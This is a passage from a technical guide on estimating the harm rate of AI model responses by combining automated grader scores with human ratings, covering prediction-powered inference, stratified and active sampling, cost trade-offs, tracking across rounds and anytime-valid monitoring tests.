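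A single weight on the raw score would usually do less well, because the share of harmful cases rarely rises in a straight line with the score. Chen and colleagues simulated a three-point grader and moved the average true value for the top score progressively further from the line through the other two. All the corrected methods still gave valid intervals, but PPI++, which uses a single weight, performed worse than methods that estimated each score's average separately or fitted a smooth curve.

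When there are many distinct scores, a common choice is monotone calibration, also called isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. If a higher score has a lower share of harmful responses than the score below it, the method merges the two. This suits graders because a higher score should mean more harm, even if the size of the increase is unknown.

A flexible mapping can also fit noise in the sample. A mapping that memorised all 1,000 ratings would leave residuals of zero, and the formula would report almost no uncertainty however badly the mapping did on the other 20,000 responses. Song and colleagues call using the same ratings to fit the mapping and estimate its error "double-dipping". In their test on house prices predicted from satellite images, it produced intervals that were too narrow and missed the true value too often.

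The usual remedy is to calculate each residual from a mapping fitted without that rating. The evaluator splits the 1,000 ratings into five folds of 200, fits the mapping on four of them and calculates residuals on the fifth, then repeats this for each fold. The evaluator then applies all five mappings to the unrated responses, averages the results, and adds the average residual. The folds make little difference with a yes-or-no grader, because the mapping has only two values. They matter more for a detailed mapping fitted to only 50 harmful responses.

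### Software and small samples

Martinon and colleagues, at the consultancy Emerton Data, describe GLIDE, an open-source Python library that implements PPI++ and several related methods for estimating averages. GLIDE's tutorial *Standard annotation budget* simulates 2,200 customer conversations, 10% of which contain invented information. The grader's estimate of that rate is 5.5%. Human ratings of 200 conversations give 7.5%, with a confidence interval from 3.8% to 11.2%. PPI++ combines the two sources and gives 8.2%, with an interval from 5.4% to 11.1%, which is as precise as an estimate from 328 human ratings alone.

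The tutorial concludes that 200 human annotations are enough. The narrower interval does show that the rate is above 5%, which the human ratings alone don't. But the human sample happened to come out 2.5 points low, and the grader's scores corrected only 0.7 points of that. Most of the chance error in a human-rated sample stays in the combined estimate.

As a rule of thumb, Martinon and colleagues recommend ordinary PPI++ intervals when there are at least 50 human ratings, and a resampling-based method when there are fewer. This threshold is too low when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 5%, about 1 in 13 samples of 50 responses would contain no harmful response, and PPI++ would then report a harm rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. The number of harmful responses in the sample is a better guide to which method to use than the number of ratings.

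Chen and colleagues calculate their intervals on the log-odds scale and convert them back, which keeps both ends between 0% and 100%. In the running example this gives 4.1% to 6.3%, slightly higher than the simple interval. The method doesn't help when the sample contains no harmful responses, because the log-odds of zero are undefined.

### Comparing two systems on the same prompts

An evaluator testing whether a new version is safer should give both versions the same prompts and have people rate both responses to each prompt in a sample. Some prompts provoke harmful responses from almost any system, and subtracting one rating from the other cancels that shared variation.

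Suppose people rate a second system's responses to the same 1,000 prompts. Both systems give a harmful response to 25 prompts, only the first does on another 25, and only the second does on 10. The harm rates are 5.0% and 3.5%. If we treat the ratings as two separate samples, the difference of 1.5 points has a standard error of 0.90 points, and its 95% interval includes zero. If we pair the ratings by prompt, each prompt has a difference of +1, −1 or 0. These differences have a variance of 0.035 − 0.015² = 0.0348, so their mean has a standard error of 0.59 points and a 95% interval from 0.3 to 2.7 points.

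The grader's scores can then improve the paired estimate in the same way as before. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts the grader's score for the second system from its score for the first, and uses this difference as the auxiliary variable for the difference in human ratings. If the two differences had a correlation of 0.5 and the grader had scored both systems on the 20,000 other prompts, the standard error would fall to 0.51 points. Some grading errors also cancel. A grader that flags any response mentioning explosives will often flag both systems' responses to the same prompt, which leaves the difference unchanged. If the grader is biased toward one system, the evaluator can measure that bias in the human-rated pairs, and the correction removes it.

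Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, handle any number of models at once by estimating a covariance matrix V for all the corrected scores. The variance of the difference between models A and B is

V(A, A) + V(B, B) − 2 V(A, B),

and the last term is the gain from using the same items. They tested the approach on five image classifiers, using each classifier's own confidence as the cheap score for its accuracy. The human labels were worth about 50% more, and rankings based on PPI++ matched the true order much better than those based on the labels alone.

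Their ranking treats two models as tied when the models' separate intervals overlap. This cautious rule can miss real differences. In the example above, the separate intervals from the human ratings, 3.6% to 6.4% and 2.4% to 4.6%, overlap even though the paired interval for the difference excludes zero.

Dorner and colleagues show that the best weights for estimating the difference between two models' scores differ from the best weights for estimating each score separately, and they derive a pair of weights for each comparison. With three or more models, each model's estimated score then varies slightly between comparisons, so A could come out ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. An evaluator who needs a full ranking can avoid this by using the same weight for a model in every comparison, but the intervals will be somewhat wider.

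## Choosing which responses people rate

An evaluator who has people rate only the flagged responses learns the grader's precision but not how much harm it misses. In the running example, rating all 1,678 flagged responses would find about 860 harmful ones, or 4.1% of the 21,000. The same ratings would be consistent with an overall harm rate of 4.1% if none of the 19,322 unflagged responses were harmful, 5.1% if 1.1% were, as in the random sample, or 8.7% if 5% were.

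### Known probabilities and weights

People can rate flagged responses more often than unflagged ones as long as every response has a known chance of selection above zero. The evaluator then weights each rating by one over that chance:

harm rate = (1/N) × sum of (rating / selection probability) over the rated responses,

where N is the number of responses in the full set. This is inverse-probability weighting. A response with a 10% chance of selection turns up in a tenth of all possible samples and counts ten times when it does, so on average it counts once.

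Suppose people rate 296 of the 1,678 flagged responses and 704 of the 19,322 unflagged ones. Each flagged rating then stands for 5.7 responses and each unflagged rating for 27.4. At the rates in the example, people would find about 152 harmful responses among the flagged ones they rate and 8 among the unflagged ones. The unweighted share would be 16%, which does not estimate the overall harm rate because people rated a larger share of the flagged responses. Weighting the ratings gives an estimate of about 1,080 harmful responses, or 5.1% of the total.

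The evaluator has to set each response's probability of selection before drawing the sample and keep a record of it. A researcher who picks out transcripts that look worrying can't say what chance each one had of being selected, so those ratings can't be used in the estimate, however useful they are for other purposes.

### Splitting the ratings between flagged and unflagged responses

Stratified sampling means sampling separately from groups, or strata. The variance of the estimate is the sum of W²S²/n over the groups, where W is a group's share of all responses, S is the standard deviation of the human ratings within the group, and n is the number of ratings it gets. For a fixed total number of ratings, the variance is smallest when each group's n is proportional to W × S. This rule, called the Neyman allocation, gives more ratings to larger groups and to groups where the ratings vary more.

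| Group | Share of responses (W) | Share harmful | Standard deviation (S) | W × S | Best split of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8% | 51.3% | 0.500 | 0.040 | 296 |
| Unflagged | 92% | 1.1% | 0.104 | 0.095 | 704 |

The unflagged group still gets most of the ratings because it is much larger. The standard error is 0.43 percentage points, or 0.44 after allowing for error in the flag rate, which is estimated from 21,000 responses. With 1,000 random ratings, the standard error was 0.69 points without the grader and 0.55 with PPI++. About 390 ratings split in the best proportions would give the same standard error as 1,000 random ratings without the grader.

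The split doesn't have to be exact.

| Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 920 | 0.55 points |
| 150 | 850 | 0.47 points |
| 296 | 704 | 0.44 points |
| 500 | 500 | 0.47 points |
| 900 | 100 | 0.97 points |

The sample in the first row has the same proportions as the full set, and it does as well as PPI++ did with a random sample. The last row is worse than ignoring the grader, because each of the few harmful responses found among the unflagged ones has a weight of 193.

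This kind of plan needs a guess at the harm rate in each group, usually from an earlier round. A moderately wrong guess makes the estimate only slightly less precise. If the evaluator guessed that only one unflagged response in 1,000 was harmful, the formula would give that group 421 ratings, and the standard error would be 0.50 points. But if the guess were one in 10,000, the group would get only 187 ratings, and the standard error would rise to 0.72 points. The evaluator would also have a one-in-eight chance of finding no harmful responses among those 187, and would then report about 4.1% with an interval that was far too narrow.

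### Why this doesn't contradict the factor-two limit

With the best split, each rating is as useful as about 2.5 ratings of randomly chosen responses. This seems impossible because it exceeds both the ceiling of 1.62 for this grader and the more general limit of 2.08 from Dorner and colleagues.

Those ceilings are calculated for rated responses drawn at random from the full set, as in standard PPI. About 8% of the ratings then go to flagged responses, and the only choice left is how to combine the results. Stratified sampling changes which responses people rate. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, call it "a fundamentally different sampling model from standard PPI".

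A stratified design can far exceed the limit, as an extreme case shows. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful and a grader flags all of them, plus an equal number of harmless ones. With unlimited grader scores, rating a randomly chosen response would be worth 1.9 ratings without the grader. If people rated only flagged responses, each rating would be worth 19. But the evaluator would need to know already that the grader missed no harmful responses, which requires rating many unflagged ones.

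### Finer groups and other ways to divide the responses

With a grader that gives scores, responses can be split into more than two groups. In the earlier example with four score bands, the Neyman allocation would give 143 ratings to the highest band, 139 and 203 to the next two, and 515 to the lowest. The standard error would fall to 0.37 points. The allocation to the lowest band relies on a harm rate of 0.5%, estimated from only four harmful responses, so the real gain could easily be smaller.

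Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such designs on data where people had already rated everything. They hid the ratings, revealed only those for the items each design selected, and compared the resulting estimate with the result from all the ratings. Three of the four datasets record which of two chatbot responses people preferred. The fourth contains 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, with yes-or-no ratings of whether the cited evidence supports the answer. In the main tests, they revealed the ratings for a quarter of the items.

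Dividing the responses into ten groups by score and sampling each group in proportion to its size worked well. Without the groups, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and up to three times as high on the question-answering data. After grouping, even the best possible linear correction of the PPI++ kind would have reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores. With a yes-or-no grader, the correction would have no effect, since all responses in a group have the same score.

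Dividing ratings unevenly among groups was riskier. Liu and colleagues set the number of ratings per group from the grader's own probabilities, assuming that a group with scores near 0 or 1 needs few ratings. This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the grader's scores for the highest-scoring group were almost 1, so the rule cut that group from 25 ratings to 5, but people rated only 77% of its responses positive. Making the probabilities less extreme before using them to divide the ratings helped in 20 of 27 tests.

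A grader's confidence is therefore a poor basis for deciding how many human ratings a group needs, and past human ratings of similar responses are a better one. Software may not use those past ratings by default. For example, Martinon and colleagues describe the Neyman option in GLIDE as measuring variation in the grader's labels. If the groups are "flagged" and "unflagged", those labels don't vary within a group, so the evaluator has to work out separately how to divide the ratings between the groups.

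A pilot sample from the current round could supply the missing information. Liu and colleagues tried this by spending a fifth or more of the ratings on a pilot, using its results to split the rest, and then pooling all the ratings. On the question-answering data, this did worse for every system than splitting by the grader's probabilities, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. Averaging the two splits gave a lower error for 17 of the 19 systems, but the intervals still contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. When pilot results affect how many more ratings a group gets, they also affect their own weight in the average, which introduces bias. Using earlier rounds to set the split avoids this bias.

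Evaluators can also group responses by topic, language or type of system. Fisch and colleagues run PPI++ separately in each group, using a different weight on the grader's scores for each, then average the results in proportion to group size. For an average such as a harm rate, they prove that in large samples the estimate's variance is no higher than with ordinary PPI++. Any gain comes from differences in the grader's accuracy between groups.

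Martinon and colleagues tried this on the R-Judge conversations, with the five application areas as groups. With the stratified method, the 100 expert labels gave an estimate about as precise as 157 labels would give on their own, compared with 143 for PPI++ without groups. Their minimum of 50 human labels applies to each group here, but the groups in this test averaged only 20. The intervals still contained the true rate about as often as they should. However, if the harm rate were 5%, a group of 20 labeled responses would often include no harmful ones.

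Too many groups can also waste ratings. In one test by Liu and colleagues, 100 ratings had to cover 40 groups, and 30 of those groups got only two ratings each. Using half as many score bands reduced the error.

### Choosing response by response

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give every response its own selection probability. For response i, let gᵢ be the grader's score, yᵢ the human rating and πᵢ the probability that people rate it. The estimate is

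(1/N) × sum over all responses of [ gᵢ + (yᵢ − gᵢ) × rᵢ / πᵢ ],

where rᵢ is 1 if people rated the response and 0 if they didn't. If all the probabilities are equal, this is plain PPI. Zrnic and Candès show that the variance is lowest when πᵢ is proportional to the typical size of the grader's error on responses like i, measured as the square root of the expected squared error. In the running example this brings back the Neyman allocation, provided that the scores are the harm rates in the two groups. The typical error is 0.500 for flagged responses and 0.104 for unflagged ones, so flagged responses should be 4.8 times as likely to get a rating.

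Nobody knows the expected errors in advance, so evaluators have to predict them using a second model or the first model's stated confidence. Predicting an error near zero can distort the estimate. If a missed harmful response had a selection probability of 0.1% and people rated it, its weight of 1,000 would add 4.8 percentage points to the estimated harm rate. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the targeted probabilities with a constant one. With an equal mix, their default when labels arrive one at a time, every response in the example would have a selection probability of at least 2.4%, and one missed response could add at most 0.2 points.

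The experiments used surveys and protein data. In a Pew survey taken after the 2020 US election, a model predicted from people's backgrounds whether they approved of a politician's messaging. Targeted sampling needed about 25% fewer answers than PPI with random sampling to get a confidence interval of the same width, and over 70% fewer than random sampling without a model. On census data, it needed over 60% fewer answers than PPI. But targeted sampling could do worse than random sampling when the model was trained on only ten examples and never updated. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes the same weakness, with poor uncertainty scores leading to noisy estimates and wide intervals, and proposes a more cautious version of the method.

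Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, question whether the targeting helps. They reran the original paper's public code on the Pew survey and changed only the mix. A constant probability, with no targeting, gave slightly narrower intervals than the default. It was also about as good, and often better, on politeness ratings, wine reviews and a synthetic dataset.

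The paper also proves that if a rule adapts to past labels but ignores the current response, it should settle on the highest constant rate the budget allows. Such a rule can't tell one response from another, so it can't favour the informative ones. The proof doesn't cover rules that look at the current response, so the only evidence against those comes from the four datasets.

Targeting can help more when the expected error varies more between responses. If the scores match the harm rates and the expected errors are known exactly, a constant rate requires 1 + CV² times as many ratings as the best targeted rule, where CV is the standard deviation of the expected error divided by its mean. If half the responses in a survey had an expected error of 0.3 and the other half 0.5, the factor would be only 1.06, and a poor uncertainty model could easily cancel that gain. In the running example, the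 factor is 1.63. Safety monitoring is a better case for targeting than most of these experiments because harmful responses are rare and a reasonable grader concentrates them in a small group.

Even so, simple grouping seems to provide most of the benefit. On the question-answering data, Liu and colleagues found that the robust method beat a version of itself with random sampling for 18 of the 19 systems. It beat proportional sampling from ten score groups for only four systems, while the original method beat it for seven. On R-Judge, active sampling made 100 labels worth 148, slightly fewer than stratifying by application area did.

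Response-by-response selection also makes the number of ratings unpredictable. In the running example, the expected total is 1,000, and the actual number would typically differ from that by about 30. An evaluator who has booked raters for a fixed number of hours may prefer to fix the number of responses rated in each group.

### How many responses to grade for each rating

The evaluator must also decide how much of the budget to spend on the grader. With n human ratings and N graded responses, the variance of the estimate has the form

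A/n + B/N.

A is the variance left in the human ratings once the grader's score is known, and B is the variance that the score explains. If a rating costs c_r and a grade costs c_g, the total cost is n × c_r + N × c_g. Multiplying the variance by the cost gives

A c_r + B c_g + A c_g × (N/n) + B c_r × (n/N).

Only the last two terms depend on the ratio of n to N. Their product is fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

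n/N = √( (A × c_g) / (B × c_r) ).

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives this rule for randomly chosen ratings. A is the grader's mean squared error, and B is the variance of the human ratings minus A. In the running example, the raw verdicts have a mean squared error of 0.048, slightly more than the variance of the human ratings, so B is negative and the rule is to have people rate every response. After the evaluator replaces each verdict with the harm rate in its group, A is 0.0294 and B is 0.0181.

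If a human rating costs 1,000 times as much as a grade, the best ratio is √(0.0294 / (0.0181 × 1,000)) = 0.040, or one human rating for every 25 graded responses. The example has one for every 21. At this cost ratio, using the grader reduces the total cost of reaching a given standard error by about 35%. If a rating cost only ten times as much as a grade, perhaps because grading required running an expensive model on a long transcript, the best ratio would be one rating for every 2.5 graded responses, and the saving would be only about 4%. The Neyman split lowers A to 0.0183, so fewer ratings are needed, and the best ratio when a rating costs 1,000 times as much as a grade becomes one in 32.

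Small departures from the best ratio of grades to ratings add little to the cost. Grading 100 responses per rating instead of 25 would make the same precision cost about 5% more. Grades beyond that add little precision. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) combined 30 human-annotated search queries with 60,000 graded by Claude 3 Sonnet for $946. Grading only 3,000 gave nearly the same standard error, and would have cost about $47 at the same price per query.

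Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a targeted version, which selects responses for human rating in proportion to their expected error up to a threshold and always selects those above it. In their simulations, the advantage over human ratings alone disappeared when the grader's squared error was large compared with the variance of the ratings. They also describe a "cold start" problem, in which both versions need A and B before there are any ratings to estimate them from. In monitoring, evaluators can usually estimate A and B from the previous round.

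### When harm is rare

If 0.1% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would contain one harmful response on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none. Even if people rate all 1,000 responses harmless, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 0.3%, because the bound after n harmless ratings is about 3/n.

About 98% of the grader's flags would be false. The Rogan-Gladen correction would be useless, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in the grader's estimated specificity would move the estimated harm rate by 0.13 points, more than the true rate. With 1,000 random ratings, the standard error of the specificity would be about 0.6 points.

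Stratified sampling still helps. The best split is about 290 flagged and 710 unflagged responses, which lowers the standard error from 0.10 to 0.06 percentage points. To reduce the standard error to a quarter of the harm rate, the evaluator would need about 6,100 ratings split in the same proportions, or 16,000 from simple random sampling.

Lowering the grader's threshold can reduce the number of ratings further. Suppose a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 98% and reduced specificity to 90%. The grader would flag 10% of responses, and 99% of those flags would be false. That would make a Rogan-Gladen estimate very unreliable, but in a stratified design it would halve the number of ratings needed, to about 3,200, because the unflagged group would contain so little harm that it would need few ratings. A stratified design uses the grader to narrow down where harm might be, so a missed harmful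 response matters more than a false flag.

The usual confidence intervals are unreliable at these rates. With 710 unflagged ratings at the original threshold, there is an 86% chance of finding no missed harm. The estimate then leaves out the fifth of all harm that the grader misses. Finding one harmful response among the 710 raises the estimate by 0.14 percentage points. The evaluator should report an upper bound based on exact confidence limits for each group. After 710 harmless ratings, the harm rate among unflagged responses could still be as high as 0.4%.

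### How much random sampling to keep

Some of the responses people rate should always be drawn at random from the full set, regardless of the grader's scores. This random sample helps catch groups of responses that the grader confidently misjudges. The evaluator can also reuse it to test a new grader or threshold without correcting for how the old one affected which responses were chosen.

Drawing part of the sample at random often doesn't increase the standard error. In the running example, a random draw of 765 responses would contain about 61 flagged and 704 unflagged ones. Adding 235 more flagged responses gives exactly the Neyman split, so the standard error is the lowest possible even though about three-quarters of the sample was drawn at random.

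With rare harm and the lower threshold, the best split draws only about a third of the ratings at random. Increasing that to half would raise the standard error from 0.045 to 0.047 points. Half is a sensible minimum in both cases, and it matches the default mix of Zrnic and Candès. The random part should also include at least 300 unflagged responses for each system with its own published rate. If people find no harm in those responses, that is enough to rule out a harm rate above 1% among the system's unflagged responses.

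An evaluator who mainly wants to rank systems has a reason to rely more on proportional sampling. Liu and colleagues compared the 19 question-answering systems using 250 ratings each. Splitting the ratings by the grader's probabilities gave a lower error for most individual systems, but it identified the best system in 97.2% of runs, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. With 100 ratings per system, splitting by probabilities picked the wrong system 14% of the time, compared with 10% for proportional sampling.

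## Tracking the harm rate from round to round

An evaluator who repeats the test every week has to decide whether to have people rate new responses each time or reuse ratings from an earlier round. New ratings cost money every week. If the evaluator reuses old ratings, each new round needs only the grader's scores, but the result depends on an assumption that the evaluator can't confirm from those scores.

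National statistics offices face the same choice. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) describes an office that uses a classifier to count, for example, houses with solar panels in aerial photographs. Checking a new sample by hand every month or quarter costs too much, so the office would like to keep using the error rates it measured at the start.

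### Two changes seen through old ratings

Suppose the evaluator in the running example has the 1,000 old ratings and nothing newer. People called 5.0% of those responses harmful, and the grader flagged 7.8%. Every correction described so far then turns a new flag rate into a harm rate in the same way:

harm rate = 5.0% + weight × (new flag rate − 7.8%).

Rogan-Gladen uses a weight of 1/J, or 1.32. Plain PPI becomes a fixed subtraction of the old 2.8-point gap from every new flag rate, so its weight is 1. PPI++ becomes a regression mapping, which assumes people would still find harm in 51.3% of flagged responses and 1.1% of unflagged ones. Its weight is the difference between those shares, 0.50.

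If the harm rate rises from 5% to 8% and the grader's error rates stay the same, the flag rate rises to 0.80 × 8% + 0.04 × 92% = 10.1%. If instead the harm rate stays at 5% and the grader's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, the flag rate falls to 0.60 × 5% + 0.04 × 95% = 6.8%.

| Method, using old ratings | What it assumes hasn't changed | Harm rises to 8% | Harm stays at 5%, sensitivity falls |
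|---|---|---|---|
| Old human ratings alone | The harm rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Regression mapping | The share of flagged and of unflagged responses that are harmful | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Fixed difference | The gap between flag rate and harm rate | 7.3% | 4.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 8.0% | 3.7% |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is exactly right when harm rises, but it is the least accurate estimate when the grader changes. In that case it shows harm falling by a quarter, although the system is as harmful as before and the grader is missing more of the harm. No single weight is right in both cases, because the correct weight is 1.32 when harm rises and zero when the grader's sensitivity falls. A flag rate of 6.8% is equally consistent with a safer system and unchanged grader error rates, or an unchanged system and new error rates, and more grader scores would not help to distinguish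 the two.

Meertens and colleagues derive the error of the regression mapping when the harm rate changes and the grader's error rates don't. With h, f, sensitivity and specificity all from the old sample, the mapping loses this share of any change:

[ h × sens(1 − sens) + (1 − h) × spec(1 − spec) ] / [ f(1 − f) ].

In the running example, the mapping misses 62% of the change, so it captures only 1.1 points of the three-point rise. A larger old sample would not reduce this loss. The 38% it captures equals the grader's squared correlation with the human ratings, so the mapping is least responsive when the grader is poor.

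The mapping can still be the better choice for small changes, because its estimates vary less. In the running example with the old ratings, its mean squared error is lower than Rogan-Gladen's as long as the harm rate has moved by less than about 1.2 points. But evaluators track a harm rate to notice when it moves. Meertens and colleagues advise against using the mapping on time series unless each period has new labelled data.

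### Which correction to trust

Two papers recommend different corrections, and each recommendation holds in the situation that the paper studies. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan-Gladen because it stays unbiased when the true rate shifts, while Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++ because it is more precise.

In their simulation, Lee and colleagues fixed the true rate at 50% in the responses being measured and varied it from 25% to 75% in the human-rated set. Only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased. But they gave the grader the same error rates in both sets, so the simulation covers only the left-hand case in the table. Lee and colleagues call the assumption of equal error rates mild because evaluators usually keep the same grader and prompt. Chen and colleagues assume that the rated responses are a random sample of the responses being measured, and leave shifts between the two to future work.

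A grader's error rates can change even when the grader doesn't. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives an example with three classes, in which a classifier mistakes a quarter of class C for class A but never mistakes class B for class A. If C grows from half to three quarters of the cases outside A, the classifier's specificity for A falls from 87.5% to 81%, even though it is as accurate on each class as before.

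The same can happen with harmless responses. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of short refusals and 10% of refusals that discuss the topic. If two thirds of the refusals are short, specificity is 96%. If a new version of the system makes the two kinds equally common, specificity falls to 94.5%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates gives a harm rate of 6.9% when the true rate is still 5%.

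Fresh random ratings remove most of the conflict because the rated and unrated responses then come from the same week. The estimate is unbiased at any weight, so the evaluator can choose the weight for precision alone, which favours PPI++. With reused ratings, the weight has to remove bias instead. Fiedler shows that if the grader's error rates are the same in both sets, the weight that removes the bias is 1/J, which makes PPI++ equivalent to Rogan-Gladen.

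Collecting 200 fresh ratings a week can be nearly as precise as relying on the 1,000 old ones. If people rate 200 random responses, which takes about seven hours at two minutes each, PPI++ has a standard error of 1.2 points. Splitting the 200 between flagged and unflagged responses in the best proportions lowers it to about 0.96. Rogan-Gladen with the 1,000 old ratings has a standard error of 0.92, but that figure leaves out any error from a change in the grader's behaviour.

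### Pooling several rounds

A standard error of 1.2 points is large next to a harm rate of 5%, so the evaluator will want to combine weeks. The simplest way is a moving average. The average of the last four weekly estimates has a standard error of 0.61 points, half that of a single week.

The drawback of a four-week average is that it lags behind changes in the harm rate. If the rate jumps from 5% to 8%, the average is 5.8% in the first week and reaches 8% only in the fourth. If the rate rises steadily, the average is a week and a half behind.

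A state-space model replaces the fixed window with an assumption about how fast the harm rate moves. In its basic form it has two equations:

harm rate this week = harm rate last week + drift,

estimate this week = harm rate this week + sampling error.

Each week the model moves its smoothed figure part of the way towards the new estimate:

new figure = old figure + K × (this week's estimate − old figure).

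K is larger when the assumed drift is large or the weekly estimates are precise. With a weekly standard error of 1.2 points and a typical drift of 0.3 points a week, K settles at 0.22 and the smoothed figure has a standard error of 0.57 points. After a sudden jump, the smoothed figure reflects half of the change after about three weeks and 90% after about ten.

If the evaluator assumed a drift of 0.1 points instead, the reported standard error would fall to 0.34, but the reported harm rate would take more than eight weeks to reflect half of a sudden jump. Its interval would be much too narrow in the meantime, because the model assumes such jumps are nearly impossible. An evaluator can estimate the drift from past rounds, but a long quiet period will produce a small estimate and make the model slow to respond to a later change. The model's advantage over a moving average is that it handles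 missing weeks and weeks with unequal numbers of ratings.

The model can also take in the flag rate as an auxiliary series, a second set of weekly figures related to the harm rate. The human-rated share then enters as its own series, and the flag rate gets a third equation:

flag rate this week = baseline + J × harm rate this week + sampling error.

If the evaluator fixes the baseline and J at their old values, the model relies on the flag rate as fully as Rogan-Gladen does, and its harm estimate has the same error when the grader's sensitivity falls. If the baseline can drift as well as the harm rate, a jump in the flag rate at first shifts the harm estimate by less than it would if the baseline were fixed. Human ratings from the following weeks then confirm or reverse the shift.

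An evaluator can get a similar effect without the model by averaging only the correction:

0.5 × this week's flag rate + four-week average of (human rating − 0.5 × grader's verdict).

Its standard error is also 0.61 points. If harm jumps to 8% and the grader's error rates hold, this estimate shows 6.6% in the first week, while the plain moving average shows 5.8%. But if sensitivity falls to 60% and harm stays the same, the estimate dips to 4.6% and takes until the fourth week to recover, while the plain average stays at 5.0%. The better choice depends on whether the evaluator expects the system or the grader's errors to change more often. A published trend should probably use the plain average, because it doesn't show improvements that haven't happened.

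### Checking every week

Tracking usually leads to a decision each week about whether the harm rate has risen enough to act. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate for a single use. If the harm rate never changes and the evaluator runs 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%.

Smoothing reduces this somewhat, because overlapping averages tend to raise alarms together, but it doesn't solve it. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a common check that compares a grader's scores with human labels over a rolling window and tests the gap at the 5% level after every new observation. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing changed. When Li introduced a change, 16 of the check's 60 detections came before it.

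Dividing the 5% among the 52 tests would control the false alarms for a year. But the evaluator would have to fix the number of tests in advance and couldn't add a check after a worrying week.

### Tests that allow for constant checking

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below the stated level no matter when the evaluator checks the results or stops. An evaluator can build such a test through betting. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether the harm rate is above 5%, and people rate randomly chosen responses one at a time. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that harm is more common than 5%. Each harmful response doubles the stake, and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.947.

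If the harm rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the evaluator breaks even on average, and at any lower rate the evaluator loses on average. A stake that grows large is therefore evidence that the harm rate is above 5%. Statisticians call this running stake an e-process.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often luck alone can produce a large stake. In a fair or losing game, the chance that a stake of 1 ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the evaluator stops playing as soon as the stake reaches 20, the average final stake is at least 20 times the chance of getting there. That average can't exceed the starting stake of 1, because the game isn't favourable, so the chance is at most 1 in 20. The limit holds however long the game runs, so the evaluator can check the stake after every rating.

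After 150 ratings with 15 harmful responses, the stake would be 2¹⁵ × 0.947¹³⁵, or about 22, and the evaluator would raise the alarm. If the true harm rate were 10%, it would typically take about that many ratings to trigger the alarm. The evaluator may change the size of the bet during the game, but only on the basis of past ratings, because someone who could choose the bet after seeing the next rating would always win.

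The same idea gives intervals for the harm rate. The evaluator plays one game against every possible harm rate and keeps the rates against which the stake has never reached 20. The result is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with at least 95% probability, all contain the true rate, provided the rate stays constant. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) builds one from the scores of several cheap graders plus human ratings of randomly chosen items. The evaluator can stop paying for ratings as soon as the interval is narrow enough. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), people likewise label responses one at a time until it is clear whether a new model version is better.

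This freedom reduces precision. A common type of confidence sequence is about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval at the sample size the evaluator tuned it for, and the ratio is larger at other sample sizes. Matching the ordinary interval's width would take about 2.4 times as many ratings.

Monitoring several policy areas separately requires comparatively few extra ratings. With 16 areas, the alarm threshold for the stake in each area would have to rise from 20 to 320 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Because stakes grow exponentially when harm is above the limit, reaching the higher threshold takes only about twice as many ratings in the affected area.

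Separate monitoring can also detect problems that pooled monitoring misses. Li used an expensive language model instead of people as the trusted reference and simulated a drop in quality in one topic only. A pooled e-process never detected a mild drop, even when the expensive model scored 30% of the items. Separate e-processes for each topic detected it with the same budgets.

Li also tried raising the share of items that the expensive model scored as a topic's stake approached the alarm level. The adjustment is valid because it depends only on past scores. This approach cost 21% to 28% as much as scoring everything with the expensive model, but it took longer to detect the drop. On the smallest changes, it did no better than a fixed share.

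### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines an anytime-valid bound with PPI to build a monitor that uses both human ratings and grader scores. For a harm rate, the method works as follows.

1. Before monitoring starts, the evaluator estimates the baseline harm rate from human ratings and grader scores, and calculates an upper bound on it. The evaluator also sets a tolerance, the rise above the baseline that is still acceptable.
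2. At each step, people rate a few new random responses and the grader scores those and many others. The evaluator combines them as in PPI++, with the weight on the grader's scores calculated from earlier steps only.
3. The evaluator averages the estimates from all steps so far. This estimates the running harm rate, the average since monitoring began.
4. A confidence sequence gives a margin to subtract from that average. The result is a lower bound on the running harm rate that is valid at every step at once.
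5. The evaluator raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the baseline's upper bound plus the tolerance.

A false alarm can happen only if one of the two bounds is wrong. If the evaluator allows a 1% chance of error for the baseline and 4% for the running rate, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee requires random samples and independent ratings, but it holds regardless of how good the grader is or how the harm rate changes over time.

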